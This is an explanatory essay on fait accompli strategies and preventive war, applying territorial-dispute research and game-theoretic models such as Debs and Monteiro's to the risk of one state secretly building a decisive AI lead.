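# Fait accompli strategies and the danger of a secretly built AI lead

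## What is a fait accompli, and what would one look like in AI?

A fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact") is a limited gain that a state imposes without its adversary's consent, expecting the adversary to relent rather than escalate. Scholars of crises and territorial disputes apply the term to moves such as Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. A state that leads in artificial intelligence might do something similar by finishing a decisive capability in secret, so that its rivals learn of it only when they can no longer prevent it. Fear of such a move could push a state that has fallen behind to act early, based on a guess about what the other side is building.

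In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman explains the idea through a robbery. A criminal with a gun meets a wealthy man holding a wallet. The criminal can shoot the man and take the wallet. He can demand it, threaten to shoot, and wait for the man to hand it over. Or he can simply grab it and bet that the man will not attack him to get it back.

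Shooting is brute force, which means taking what one wants by defeating or disarming the adversary. Threatening is coercion, which here means getting an adversary to hand something over by threatening harm (scholars also call this compellence). Grabbing is the fait accompli. States that want a neighbour's land have the same three options, and Altman gives a case of each. Iraq used brute force when it conquered Kuwait in 1990. Germany used coercion in 1938 to obtain the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia. Russia used a fait accompli when it took Crimea, betting that neither Ukraine nor NATO would attack to recover it. It could instead have defeated the Ukrainian army and dictated terms, or demanded the peninsula under threat of attack.

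The definition specifies a limited gain because the challenger leaves the adversary able to fight, and the adversary will accept a loss only if it is small enough that a war would be worse. The challenger also takes the gain without permission. Coercion fails if nobody believes the threat, but a grab succeeds, at least at first, whether or not anyone fears the challenger. Credibility starts to matter afterwards, when the challenger wants to keep what it took.

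The move is a calculated risk because, as the definition says, the challenger only hopes that the adversary will relent. *Salami Tactics* (2021), a game-theoretic study of small, repeated faits accomplis, models the rival as accepting the loss when retaliating would do it more harm than losing the present and future influence it could expect to save by trying to reverse the move. Retaliation can mean economic sanctions as well as war. Much of the tactic's appeal is that the rival, which wanted nothing to change, must now risk escalation to undo the loss. By Altman's count, cited in the same study, states have gained territory this way far more often than by threats since the First World War.

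Surprise often helps. A defender with warning can station troops on the disputed ground, and the challenger would then have to attack them, which it hoped to avoid. But Altman lists surprise as a common feature and rightly leaves it out of the definition, because a fait accompli can also happen in the open. China built artificial islands in the disputed waters of the South China Sea in plain view, and other states still had to choose between accepting them and trying to undo them. A state could also build an AI capability openly and present its rivals with a fait accompli, provided that none of them was willing to stop it. Secrecy makes the move easier and, in the case of AI, much more alarming.

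One act can also fall into different categories depending on who is responding. When Iraq overran and annexed Kuwait, this was brute force for Kuwait, because its government had no real choice left between relenting and escalating. The United States and its partners did have that choice, and Iraq could keep its conquest only if they relented, so for them it was a fait accompli. It failed when they drove the Iraqi army out in 1991.

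Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, uses "fait accompli" more broadly than Altman does. He includes both gradual and sudden cases, and some that carry a threat. Under his usage, North Korea's small, repeated acts of violence against the alliance between South Korea and the United States count as a gradual fait accompli. The broader usage has some merit because real cases mix methods. But the narrower one is more useful for AI, because a state can build a capability without threatening anyone and threaten later, and the two steps call for different responses.

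Jackson also gives an example that did not involve conquest. In 1956 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal in a single step and without a threat. He probably did not mean to provoke the Israeli invasion that followed. Altman applies his definition to territory, but its wording is not limited to land, so it can also apply to technology. For instance, a state might build the next stage of a nuclear programme without asking its rivals for consent, leaving them to accept the new plant or attack it.

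### Completing a capability and using it

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, gives an example of what a fait accompli in AI might look like. Several nuclear powers deter a first strike by keeping submarines that nobody can find, so they can always strike back. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, the following decade would bring a century of progress at the old pace. The last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines that the United States plans would then enter service against sensing technology fifty years ahead of what planners expected it to face at the end of its service life.

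Suppose one state does this work in secret. Once it has a finished capability, meaning one that already works, it is too late for a rival to prevent this by attacking the project. Up to that point, the state has taken nothing, sunk no submarines and made no demands. Using the capability is a separate act, and it could follow any of the robber's three methods. The state could sink its rival's submarines, which is brute force. It could reveal that it can find them and demand concessions, which is coercion. Or it could occupy a disputed island and bet that a rival with a weakened deterrent will accept the loss, which is a fait accompli.

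Secret completion resembles a fait accompli because no rival consents to it, and a rival who finds out must either accept the new situation or fight an opponent who has just become stronger. But it can stay hidden for longer. Governments learn of a land grab, a military deployment that seizes disputed territory with the aim of keeping it, about as soon as the troops arrive. Pruet and colleagues think that outsiders may find it essentially impossible to see advances made inside a small data centre. A government cannot give in to something it does not know about, so until the builder reveals the capability or a rival discovers it, the builder has only a hidden lead, an advantage in AI whose size or existence its rivals do not know. It is also doubtful that a lead that could upset the whole balance of power counts as "limited".

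What happens after a capability is completed depends partly on whether it still works once rivals know about it. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale separates public capabilities, which their owner can reveal and still use, from covert ones, which rivals could neutralise if they knew of them. Nuclear weapons are public, and their owner can often get its way by threat alone. A hidden swarm of drones is covert. Its owner cannot threaten anyone with it without revealing it, so the owner has to attack to gain anything. Pimpale concludes that covert capabilities tend to do more harm. They also leave less room for a fait accompli in the strict sense, since the victim learns of the capability when it is used against them.

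### Why a rival might attack first

A state that expects a rival to complete such a capability may consider a preventive attack, which is anything from sabotage to war carried out now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. (A pre-emptive attack is instead meant to gain the advantage of striking first in a war that seems about to start anyway.) The early Cold War nearly produced an example. In the late 1940s only the United States had practical atomic weapons, and both sides knew that a Soviet bomb was on the way. As Pimpale recounts, several American hawks, including senior officers, argued for war while the advantage lasted. The plan never got beyond a strategy exercise. Dwight Eisenhower objected to the number of dead: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

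In that episode the stronger state was tempted to attack. In AI, the temptation would fall mainly on the state that others believe is lagging, while it thinks it can still prevent the shift in power.

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there is always some division that both would prefer to fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that states still fail to strike a bargain because of a commitment problem, which arises when one side cannot bind itself to keep the bargain once it is stronger.

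A simple version of his model, with invented numbers, shows the mechanism. Two states divide a territory that yields 1 unit of value a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of that value. The rising state would win a war today with a probability of 0.3, and from next year on with a probability of 0.6. If the declining state fights today, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year. If it waits, it can get at most 0.52 a year from next year, because the rising state could then expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from a war and would accept nothing less. Today, both states would prefer a permanent deal that gave the declining state 0.6 and the rising state 0.4, since the rising state can expect only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 from fighting now. But next year the rising state would do better by breaking the deal. The declining state foresees this and, if it cares about later years nearly as much as about this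 one, it fights now.

In Powell's general form of this case, with Δ for the rise in the probability of winning and d for the share of value that war destroys, the declining state fights when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

With the numbers above, the left side is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the right side is 0.2. If the rising state's chances grew only to 0.5, the left side would be 0.16 and the peace would hold. Only a large and rapid shift breaks the bargain. Both states in the example already have full information, so better intelligence would not help them. Powell finds the same mechanism when the object in dispute is itself a source of power, as in the Munich crisis of 1938, when any concession over Czechoslovakia would also strengthen Germany for the next round of bargaining.

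In AI, the problem concerns promises of restraint. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government could make that promise, wait until it had the capability, and then break it. The penalty for breaking it looks heavy today, but might seem trivial to a state that had become so much stronger.

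At its largest, the shift could give one side a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to describe advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A state would come close to this if its AI could locate and destroy all of an adversary's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or design a missile defence that let nothing through. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that analysts fear both. Either would leave the adversary unable to deter an attack with its nuclear weapons.

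Bostrom distinguished having a decisive strategic advantage from being willing to use it, much as completing a capability differs from using it. Pimpale prefers to count only what an actor might plausibly use, because a bioweapon that would kill nearly everyone gives a democracy no real advantage. That test may suit an analyst who asks who could dominate the world, but it is less reassuring to a rival government, which would have to judge the other side's willingness to act as well as its technical capabilities. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that AI could deliver a decisive strategic advantage at all. They add that rivals may fear one anyway, and that fear can prompt an attack whether or not it is correct.

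A sudden shift could come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress becomes very fast. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. He reasoned that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a better one. Rendall and colleagues describe how this feedback loop could run through software, the quality of AI chips, and the capacity to mass-produce those chips. They suggest that AI coding agents, which already do a crucial part of AI engineering, are arguably an early stage of the loop.

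If AI research speeds up, a lead of a few months could matter more in a race between states. Suppose one state's project is six months behind another's. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If automated research has cut the doubling time to one month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Nobody can really measure capability on a single scale like this, and sceptics point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. But if progress did accelerate this way, a lead that seemed harmless could become overwhelming within months.

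### States and companies

The leading state in these scenarios is usually the United States and the lagging one China. In the United States, however, private companies do most of the work on advanced AI, so the organisation that develops a capability may not be the one that uses it against another country. Patell and Guest give several reasons for considering the government and the companies together. The government can buy what companies build, and the Pentagon has already made awards of up to 200 million dollars to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Ties between the government and the companies may also grow closer, and a rival may assume they are close even if they are not.

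AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, gives some evidence of that last tendency. Chinese military researchers repeatedly connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. A government that reasons this way would see a company's secret project as a state project, even if the company's own government knew nothing about it.

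## How often do states gain by fait accompli, and do they keep what they take?

Since the First World War, states have seized pieces of one another's territory more than eight times as often as they have obtained them by threat. This ratio comes from Altman's *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), which compares his own list of land grabs with a list of territory that states handed over after an adversary publicly threatened them. For the threats, he drew on the dataset in Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011).

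Altman left out brute-force conquests of whole states, such as Iraq's conquest of Kuwait and Germany's of France. He also left out fighting during the formation of new states, when there is often no settled border to cross. The lists compare two ways of gaining part of another state's land and cannot show how much land changed hands through outright conquest.

His totals changed a little between the accepted manuscript and the published article, whose figures appear in The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?*.

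| | Accepted manuscript, 1918–2015 | Published article, 1918–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| All land grabs | 105 | 112 |
| First seizures | 77 | 84 |
| Immediate counter-seizures by the victim | 28 | 28 |
| Coerced cessions | 12 | 13 |
| Land grabs since 1945 | 75 | 82 |
| Coerced cessions since 1945 | 1 | 2 |

The extra year cannot explain the difference, because the most recent land grab in the published version is Crimea in 2014. Altman must have added or reclassified older cases, and all the changes fall after 1945. Before 1945, both versions have 30 land grabs and 11 coerced cessions, a ratio of roughly three to one. From 1945 onward, the published ratio is 41 to one.

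The headline totals count some episodes twice, because Altman recorded a victim's immediate recapture of its land as another land grab. The National Interest called this slightly misleading. Without the recaptures, there are 84 land grabs to 13 cessions, still more than six to one.

### What the count can and cannot show

These figures count only gains, so they don't show how likely a grab or a threat is to succeed. If states had made 20 threats, of which 13 succeeded, and attempted 400 grabs, of which 112 succeeded, grabs would have produced most of the gains, but a threat would have been more than twice as likely to succeed. Comparing the two requires the real number of failed attempts, and these counts leave out threats that the target refused.

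In his slides, Altman asks how each side in a dispute reached its current position and how well purely verbal demands have worked. Failed threats do not weaken his answer, since each was an attempt at coercion that gained nothing. But the evidence does not show that grabbing is safer or more reliable than making threats.

The two lists also use different criteria. A land grab counts as soon as troops take the ground, even if the defender expels them a week later, while a threat counts only if the target gives way. Altman addressed this by checking how long the gains lasted. In the manuscript, 52 of the 105 land grabs still held when the dispute ended, and 42 held for ten years without interruption. All 12 coerced cessions held until the end of the dispute, but only 4 lasted ten years. The ratio of grabs to cessions therefore drops to about four to one at the end of the dispute, but is more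 than ten to one among gains that lasted a decade.

Coerced gains were probably short-lived more because of the Second World War than because of any weakness in coercion. Nine of the 12 cessions date from 1937 to 1940, when a general war was close or had already begun. Germany's acquisition of the Sudetenland is the best-known example of coercion from those years, and Germany lost the region when it lost the war. It is also risky to generalise from the cessions, because the manuscript records only three outside those four years in almost a century.

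A simple count also gives every piece of territory the same weight. The Sudetenland had about three million inhabitants, while many land grabs took islands or mountain posts where almost nobody lived. If territory were weighted by population, coercion before 1945 would look much more important than it does in Altman's table.

Altman counted only public threats, and some governments may have given up land after private ones. This is less of a problem, because a transfer of land is hard to hide. Historians would have to have missed about eighty such cases since 1945 for coercion to have gained land as often as faits accomplis.

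A grab is harder to separate from the unspoken threat behind it. A defender relents because it fears how the challenger would respond to resistance. Russia did not need to threaten Ukraine to take Crimea, but fear of the Russian army helped it keep the peninsula. Altman attributes the whole gain to the grab. His figures are therefore good evidence that states rarely gain land by issuing demands, but weaker evidence that the power to threaten matters little.

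### How risky a land grab is

Of the 77 first seizures in the manuscript, 28 led to war, and the same number met an immediate counter-seizure. A challenger that hopes to avoid a war therefore ends up in one more than a third of the time, which is a large risk to take for what is usually a small piece of land.

Islands have been much safer targets than mainland territory. Altman counts 28 separate island seizures since 1918, or 36 counting recaptures, and only one of them provoked a war. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of these cases. If his slides use the same standard for war as his article, almost all the wars came from mainland seizures, roughly half of which led to war.

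It is less clear how often challengers kept what they took, because the 52 gains that lasted until the end of the dispute may include recaptures by the victim. If all 28 recaptures lasted, challengers kept only 24 of their 77 first seizures, or 31 per cent. If none did, they kept 52, or 68 per cent.

### Why grab instead of threatening?

Altman offers four explanations for why successful threats are rare. First, signals of resolve are often too weak. A bluffing challenger can make the same demand as a determined one, so the defender has little reason to believe either. Second, a demand gives away the advantage of surprise. Third, a demand can suggest low resolve, because the defender may reason that a truly determined state would already have acted. Fourth, the defender may treat the threat as a bluff and refuse, and the challenger must then either attack an opponent who has had warning or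 back down in public. After a fait accompli, by contrast, the defender has to decide whether to start the fighting.

All four are plausible, but Altman's totals cannot show which matters most, because each would produce many grabs and few successful threats.

Ahmer Tarar's *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016) uses game theory to model surprise as a first-strike advantage. In War on the Rocks, Jackson described the tactic in Tarar's account as the result of a commitment problem. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how surprise can prevent a bargain.

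Two states dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. If the challenger grabs it by surprise, the challenger has a 0.7 chance of keeping it, and each side loses 0.1 in the confrontation. The challenger can then expect 0.6 and the defender 0.2. Both would do better with an agreement that gave the challenger 0.7 of the territory and the defender 0.3. But negotiating reveals what the challenger wants and gives the defender time to send troops. If this cuts the chance of a successful grab to 0.3, the defender can expect 0.6 from a confrontation and will concede no more than 0.4. The challenger foresees this and grabs the territory without negotiating, because it can expect 0.6 from a surprise grab.

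Let s be the chance of success with surprise, w the chance after a warning, and c the cost of a confrontation to each side. The challenger prefers the grab to anything the defender would offer after a warning when

s − w > 2c.

The bargain fails only when the advantage of surprise is greater than the combined harm a confrontation would do to both sides. In the example, the advantage is 0.4 and the harm is 0.2, so the bargain fails. If reinforcements lowered the attacker's chance of success only to 0.55, the advantage would be 0.15. The defender would then concede up to 0.65, and the two sides could reach a deal.

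The logic resembles Powell's, but in his model the balance of power shifts with time, while here it shifts because the challenger starts to negotiate. The defender cannot credibly promise to leave the territory unguarded during the talks. A state with a secret AI project would have a similar reason to avoid talks if disclosing the project allowed rivals to interfere with it.

Shifts in power can also encourage faits accomplis. Hastey (2020), in *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, modelled a dispute in which a rising state can seize a benefit as well as bargain or fight. Power transition theory, an older account of great-power rivalry, holds that a rising state challenges a declining one only when it has nearly caught up. In Hastey's model, any shift in power can trigger a fait accompli if the rising state is dissatisfied with what it has and would lose little enough by the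 move. Preventive war is also more likely in his model than in earlier formal models.

Hastey compared the model with two of China's maritime disputes. China seized territory it disputed with its Southeast Asian neighbours in the South China Sea, but held back in the East China Sea, where its rival was Japan. China was gaining strength in both places, so in the model the difference has to come mainly from what China would lose by making the move, and Japan and its American ally could make that loss very large. The cases fit the theory well, but two disputes that both involve China are a narrow test, and Japan differs from the Philippines or Vietnam in many other ways.

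### Which places states seize

States tend to choose places where they can advance without obviously starting a war. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a geographical grey area, such as an island between the main territories of two states or a stretch of border whose course was ambiguous. Even if the defender has drawn a red line, a limit it warns its adversary not to cross, the challenger can often gain something in a grey area without clearly crossing that line.

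Altman argues that crises more generally work this way. He concluded from declassified documents on the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that states often look for weak points in the other side's red lines and take what they can without firing first. Scholars had usually described a crisis instead as a contest in which each side tries to prove that it is willing to fight. The two-thirds figure is suggestive, but it would be more informative alongside a count of how much disputed territory is grey to begin with, because states seldom argue over land whose ownership is clear.

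According to Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), states seeking conquest before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war. They have increasingly picked places with few inhabitants and no garrison.

Altman concludes from this change that states have learned to avoid aggression that is likely to cause a war, and that conquest became rarer because war did. Other scholars had credited a territorial integrity norm, a shared rule against taking land by force, and believed that conquest had almost ended by 1975. Seizures of small and empty places violate that norm too, so they should have declined along with other seizures if the norm were the cause, but they have not. If Altman is right, a state that saw a way to gain a great deal without war could not count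 on respect for the status quo to restrain its rivals.

His book *Taking Territory* (Altman, 2026) extends the data to 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. The new total includes failed attempts and appears to include large conquests as well as small seizures, so comparing it with the 112 land grabs cannot show that faits accomplis have become more common since the 2017 article. The book does strengthen the warning about risk, because Altman traces many of the wars since 1945 to faits accomplis that went wrong.

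### Crimea and the Falklands

The two most famous cases went against the usual pattern. Crimea had about two million inhabitants and thousands of Ukrainian troops, which should have made it a dangerous target, but Russia seized it with little fighting. The Falkland Islands looked like an ideal target because they had about 1,800 people and fewer than a hundred British marines, and lay some 8,000 miles from Britain, but Argentina's seizure of them led to a war.

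In late February 2014, Russian soldiers without insignia took control of key buildings in Crimea and surrounded Ukrainian bases. Ukraine's president had just fled and a new government was still taking office. Ukrainian troops on the peninsula mostly did not fight, and Russia annexed Crimea in March. Western governments responded with sanctions, but nobody attacked to recover the territory, and Russia still held it ten years later.

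Kofman (2020), in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy*, calls Crimea a classic fait accompli but also a relative outlier because of its size. He stresses that Russia took territory it considered rightfully its own from a weaker state without allies. Russia's limited aim also mattered. An article in The National Interest, published several years before the full-scale invasion, argued that Ukraine would almost certainly have fought if Russia had gone for Kyiv. Ukraine did fight when Russia went for Kyiv in 2022. By then Russia was trying to win by brute force, which also put its hold on Crimea at risk.

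Argentina's military government seized the Falklands on 2 April 1982. It had some reason to think Britain cared little about the islands, because Britain had announced plans to withdraw HMS Endurance, its naval patrol ship in the area. Britain nevertheless sent a naval task force and retook the islands in June, in a war that killed about 900 people. Kofman treats the case as a misjudgement of resolve. Argentina did not expect Britain to send its navy, and he suggests that this surprised the navy too.

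The contrast supports Kofman's wider argument that the military balance alone does not decide whether a state attempts a fait accompli. He thinks it matters more how much each side values the territory and whether the challenger expects the other side to fight. Weaker states have tried it against stronger ones, as Pakistan did against India. But Kofman's argument explains the decision to seize territory better than it explains the result. Argentina could ignore British naval power when it chose to act, but it lost the islands because Britain had enough naval power to retake them.

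Both challengers had to guess how their adversary would react, and only one guessed correctly. The number of inhabitants or the size of a garrison can help a challenger make such a guess, but a challenger can't tell from either how a particular government will react to a humiliation.

### When victims hold back and when they fight

In roughly a third of territorial faits accomplis, the victim does not immediately try to reverse the loss. Governments tend to hold back only when the lost territory is not vital and they also expect to gain something from restraint, such as a better overall settlement or keeping their forces available for a more pressing threat.

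When victims do try to reverse the loss, they usually succeed, because the challenger expected an easy conquest and often gives up when the territory turns out to be hard to hold. It may also discover that it underestimated the victim's resolve and overestimated how much other countries would support it, as Argentina did.

Governments that expect to lose are less likely to fight, so the victims that tried to recover their land probably had better prospects than those that did not. Their successes therefore don't show that every victim could have recovered its land by trying.

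The pattern fits Altman's figures. If a third of challengers keep their gains because the victim holds back, and fewer than half of the others keep theirs when the victim tries to reverse them, challengers would keep between a third and two-thirds of what they seize, almost the same range as before.

A victim can also respond with a fait accompli of its own. Japan and China both claim the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls. Altman suggests that if China seized only the largest island, Japan could occupy the smaller ones that were still empty. This would go further than a protest without attacking the Chinese troops, and China would then have to decide whether to escalate.

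All of these responses require either something to take back or a comparable gain within reach, and a finished AI capability might offer neither.

### Why states take such risks for small gains

The material value of land often doesn't explain why actors risk seizing it. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that resources and ethnic ties account for few of the escalations since 1945. They think actors more often seize territory to be seen seizing it. They trace many attempts to career incentives inside armed forces, where an officer can benefit from a bold operation even if the country gains little.

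*Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, a dissertation that combines statistical tests with case studies including the Falklands, finds that land grabs also become more likely as turbulence at home increases. Leaders who face a high risk of overthrow and lack good information about the adversary may make grabs that are more likely to escalate. Argentina's government fits this description, since it faced an economic crisis and public protests when it sent troops to the Falklands.

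These motives make the territorial record a limited guide to secret technology. A government that wants to impress its public or its officers needs an audience, and a hidden AI programme would have none until somebody revealed it. A government might still start such a programme for security or military advantage, but the research on land grabs would then be little help in estimating how often to expect it.

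### Faits accomplis between nuclear powers

The closest precedents for a contest over AI may lie outside the data on land grabs. Kofman observes that faits accomplis between modern great powers, especially nuclear ones, are usually attempts to improve a strategic position rather than to gain territory. In one of his two examples, the Soviet Union secretly moved nuclear missiles to Cuba in 1962, and the United States discovered them and forced a crisis that ended in their removal. In the other, Russian troops occupied the airport at Pristina, in Kosovo, in 1999 before NATO peacekeepers could reach it. Each move left the United States to choose between accepting a worse position and risking a clash.

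Nuclear weapons do not reliably prevent such clashes. Altman begins with two times that nuclear powers had fought each other by 2018: China and the Soviet Union over a river island in 1969, and India and Pakistan in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999. He thought a miscalculated fait accompli was probably the most likely way for a war to start between the United States and either Russia or China. Kofman agrees that a failed attempt could start such a war, but he objects when American planners use the term for an invasion of Taiwan or all three Baltic states. Those would be large wars of conquest, and the attacker could hardly expect its victims to relent.

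Altman's long list of land grabs has no equivalent for strategic positions, so nobody can say how often a fait accompli succeeds in gaining one. Kofman adds that the militarily weaker side often makes such moves to improve its position. In AI, however, the state best placed to make one in secret might already be ahead.

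## Why can a secret build-up lead to war when an open one need not?

A state that can watch a rival's weapons programme from the start can threaten to attack before the weapons are ready. If the threat is believable, the rival gains nothing by starting. If the programme can be kept secret, the rival may hope to finish before anyone notices, and the state that fears this may attack without proof. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, built a game-theoretic model of this problem and used it to explain the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

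In Powell's model, power shifts regardless of what the two governments do, as it does when one economy outgrows another. Debs and Monteiro observe that most large and rapid shifts come instead from military investments, which a government can decide not to make. A threat of attack may therefore be enough to prevent the shift, provided that the government considering the investment expects its rival to notice it.

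### The model step by step

Two states share something worth 1 unit a year, such as a disputed territory. One of them, the suspect, can invest in new arms. The other, the watcher, has to work out whether the suspect is doing so. In the first year, events run in this order:

1. The suspect decides whether to invest. The arms arrive only in the second year.
2. If the suspect has invested, the watcher receives a signal with probability p. If the suspect has not invested, no signal ever comes.
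3. The watcher either attacks or offers the suspect a share of the year's value.
4. If the watcher makes an offer, the suspect accepts it or goes to war.

An attack in the first year destroys the investment and preserves the old balance of power. In the second year the watcher makes another offer. If the arms have arrived, the watcher has to offer more, because the suspect would do better in a war than before. The detection probability p is the chance that the watcher notices the build-up in time to stop it.

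Besides p, the outcome depends on three quantities:

- D is the discounted gain in power, meaning the extra share that the suspect could obtain next year with the new arms, at this year's value.
- k is the cost of investing.
- C is the total cost of war, meaning the value that a war this year would destroy.

The watcher bears all of C because it makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. It never gives the suspect more than the suspect could expect from fighting, so it keeps everything that peace saves. D also measures the watcher's loss from the new arms, since the watcher would lose exactly what the suspect gained.

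In an invented example, the suspect could expect 0.2 from a war today and 0.7 from a war next year with the new arms. Both states value next year's payoffs at 0.9 of this year's, so D = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The watcher could expect 0.6 from a war today. The two states' payoffs from a war today add up to 0.8 out of 1, so C = 0.2. Investing reduces the suspect's payoff by k = 0.1.

### Why visible arming ends in peace

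With full visibility, p is 1. If the suspect invests, the watcher sees it and would attack, because it would lose 0.2 from a war now but 0.45 next year if it waited. The suspect foresees this and does not spend 0.1 on arms it would never get to use, so the watcher never has to carry out its threat.

The two sides would also stay at peace at other values of D. If D were smaller than C, the watcher would rather live with the new arms than fight over them, so the suspect could build them openly. If D were smaller than k, the suspect would not want the arms. As long as the watcher can see everything, no shift in power, however large, causes a war. Earlier scholars had thought a large, rapid shift was enough to cause one.

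In the worked example, this peace depends entirely on the watcher being able and willing to attack, and on the suspect knowing that.

### What changes when the watcher can miss it

Suppose the watcher notices a secret programme half the time (p = 0.5). If the suspect never armed, a watcher that saw nothing would have no reason to attack. But if the watcher never attacked after seeing nothing, the suspect would gain by arming. It would escape notice half the time and gain 0.45 when it did, which averages 0.225, more than the 0.1 it gives up to arm.

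The suspect can't always arm either. The watcher would then know it was arming even without a signal and would attack every time, so the suspect would waste its money. In the only stable outcome, neither side can predict the other. The suspect arms with some probability q. The watcher always attacks after a signal, and after no signal it keeps the peace with some probability r.

In the article's online appendix, which they revised in 2016, Debs and Monteiro prove that this happens only if all of the following hold:

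D > k, D > C, and (1 − p)D > k.

For a secret build-up to lead to war, the arms must be worth their cost to the suspect even after allowing for the chance that the watcher spots them, and the watcher must prefer war to letting the suspect get them.

To find r, consider the suspect. It gains D only if the watcher misses the programme and then also keeps the peace, which happens with probability (1 − p)r. For arming to be neither better nor worse than abstaining, (1 − p)rD must equal k. This gives

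r = k / ((1 − p)D) = 0.1 / 0.225 ≈ 0.44.

To find q, consider a watcher that has seen nothing. If it thinks the suspect is arming with probability b, attacking saves it bD on average and costs it C. It is undecided when b = C/D, which also happens to be 0.44 here. But silence is some evidence of innocence, since half of all secret programmes would have produced a signal. For the watcher to be 44 per cent suspicious after silence, it must have been more suspicious before. Working backwards with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

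q = 1 / (p + (1 − p)D/C) = 1 / 1.625 ≈ 0.62.

The number q can represent how unsure the watcher is about the kind of government it faces, so this makes sense even if governments don't choose at random.

### How often war results, and against whom

If two states played this game 100 times with these numbers, the results would on average look like this:

| What happens | Times out of 100 |
|---|---|
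| The suspect arms, and the watcher sees it and attacks | 31 |
| The suspect arms unseen, and the watcher attacks on suspicion | 17 |
| The suspect arms unseen and gets its new arms | 14 |
| The suspect does not arm, and the watcher attacks on suspicion | 21 |
| The suspect does not arm, and there is peace | 17 |

War breaks out about 69 per cent of the time. About 31 per cent of these wars are fought against a state that was not arming, and Debs and Monteiro call them mistaken. Even in these wars, the watcher made the best decision it could with the information it had.

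The suspect tries to build up in secret in 62 of the 100 games but finishes in only 14. On average it gains nothing by trying, and the watcher does no better than if it had attacked at once in every game.

Better detection helps, but unevenly. These are the results for the same D, k and C at other values of p:

| Detection probability p | Suspect arms (q) | Peace after no signal (r) | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
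|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 78% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 74% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 64% | 11% |
| 0.78 or more | 0 | 1 | 0% | none |

Raising the probability of detecting a secret build-up from 0 to 0.7 makes war only slightly less likely. At about 0.78, the risk vanishes because arming in secret is no longer worthwhile. A government that improved its intelligence from poor to fairly good might therefore see little benefit and wrongly conclude that further improvement was pointless.

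Secret arming also becomes more common as detection improves, until the probability of detection, p, reaches the threshold. A better-informed watcher is more reassured when it sees no sign of arming, so the suspect can arm more often before the watcher starts attacking on suspicion. The attacks do become steadily more accurate as detection improves.

Less damaging wars have the opposite effect on accuracy. If C fell from 0.2 to 0.1 with p at 0.5, the chance of war would fall from 69 to 64 per cent, because the suspect would arm less often. But the share of wars that are mistaken would rise from 31 to 56 per cent, because a watcher needs less suspicion to attack when war would do it less damage. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that the longer a preventive war would keep the suspect from arming, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming.

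### The leading state as the suspect

In AI, the leading state would be the suspect, because it might complete a decisive capability in secret, and the lagging state would be the watcher. Opinions differ on how large p would be. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) considers a superintelligence project unlikely to stay secret, noting that even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that the United States and China are both prone to fail at observing each other's AI development.

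The model is most useful for showing the effect of a larger expected shift in power. Suppose the new capability would let the leading state expect 0.9 from a war next year instead of 0.7. D would then be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. With p = 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the chance of war rises from 69 to 76 per cent, and the share of wars that are mistaken rises from 31 to 47 per cent. The detection probability needed for peace rises from 0.78 to 0.84.

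A larger possible loss makes the lagging state willing to attack on weaker suspicion. It would now attack after silence if it thought the chance of a secret project was above 32 per cent, rather than 44 per cent. The leading state responds by starting secret projects less often, in 48 per cent of cases instead of 62, so more of the attacks hit a state that has no secret project. A government could therefore reduce the danger from a rival's secret project while raising the risk that a suspicious rival attacks it.

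The cost of arming also matters, and it may be unusually low in AI. A missile programme has few civilian uses, but companies seeking profit would build much of what a secret AI project needs even without the project. If the extra cost of the secret part were only 0.02, the watcher would need a detection probability of about 0.96 to deter it, even with D back at 0.45.

These percentages are useful for comparing one situation with another. They are not forecasts, because nobody has measured D, k or C for AI, and two states would be unlikely to play the same game many times.

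### When an attack costs more than it prevents

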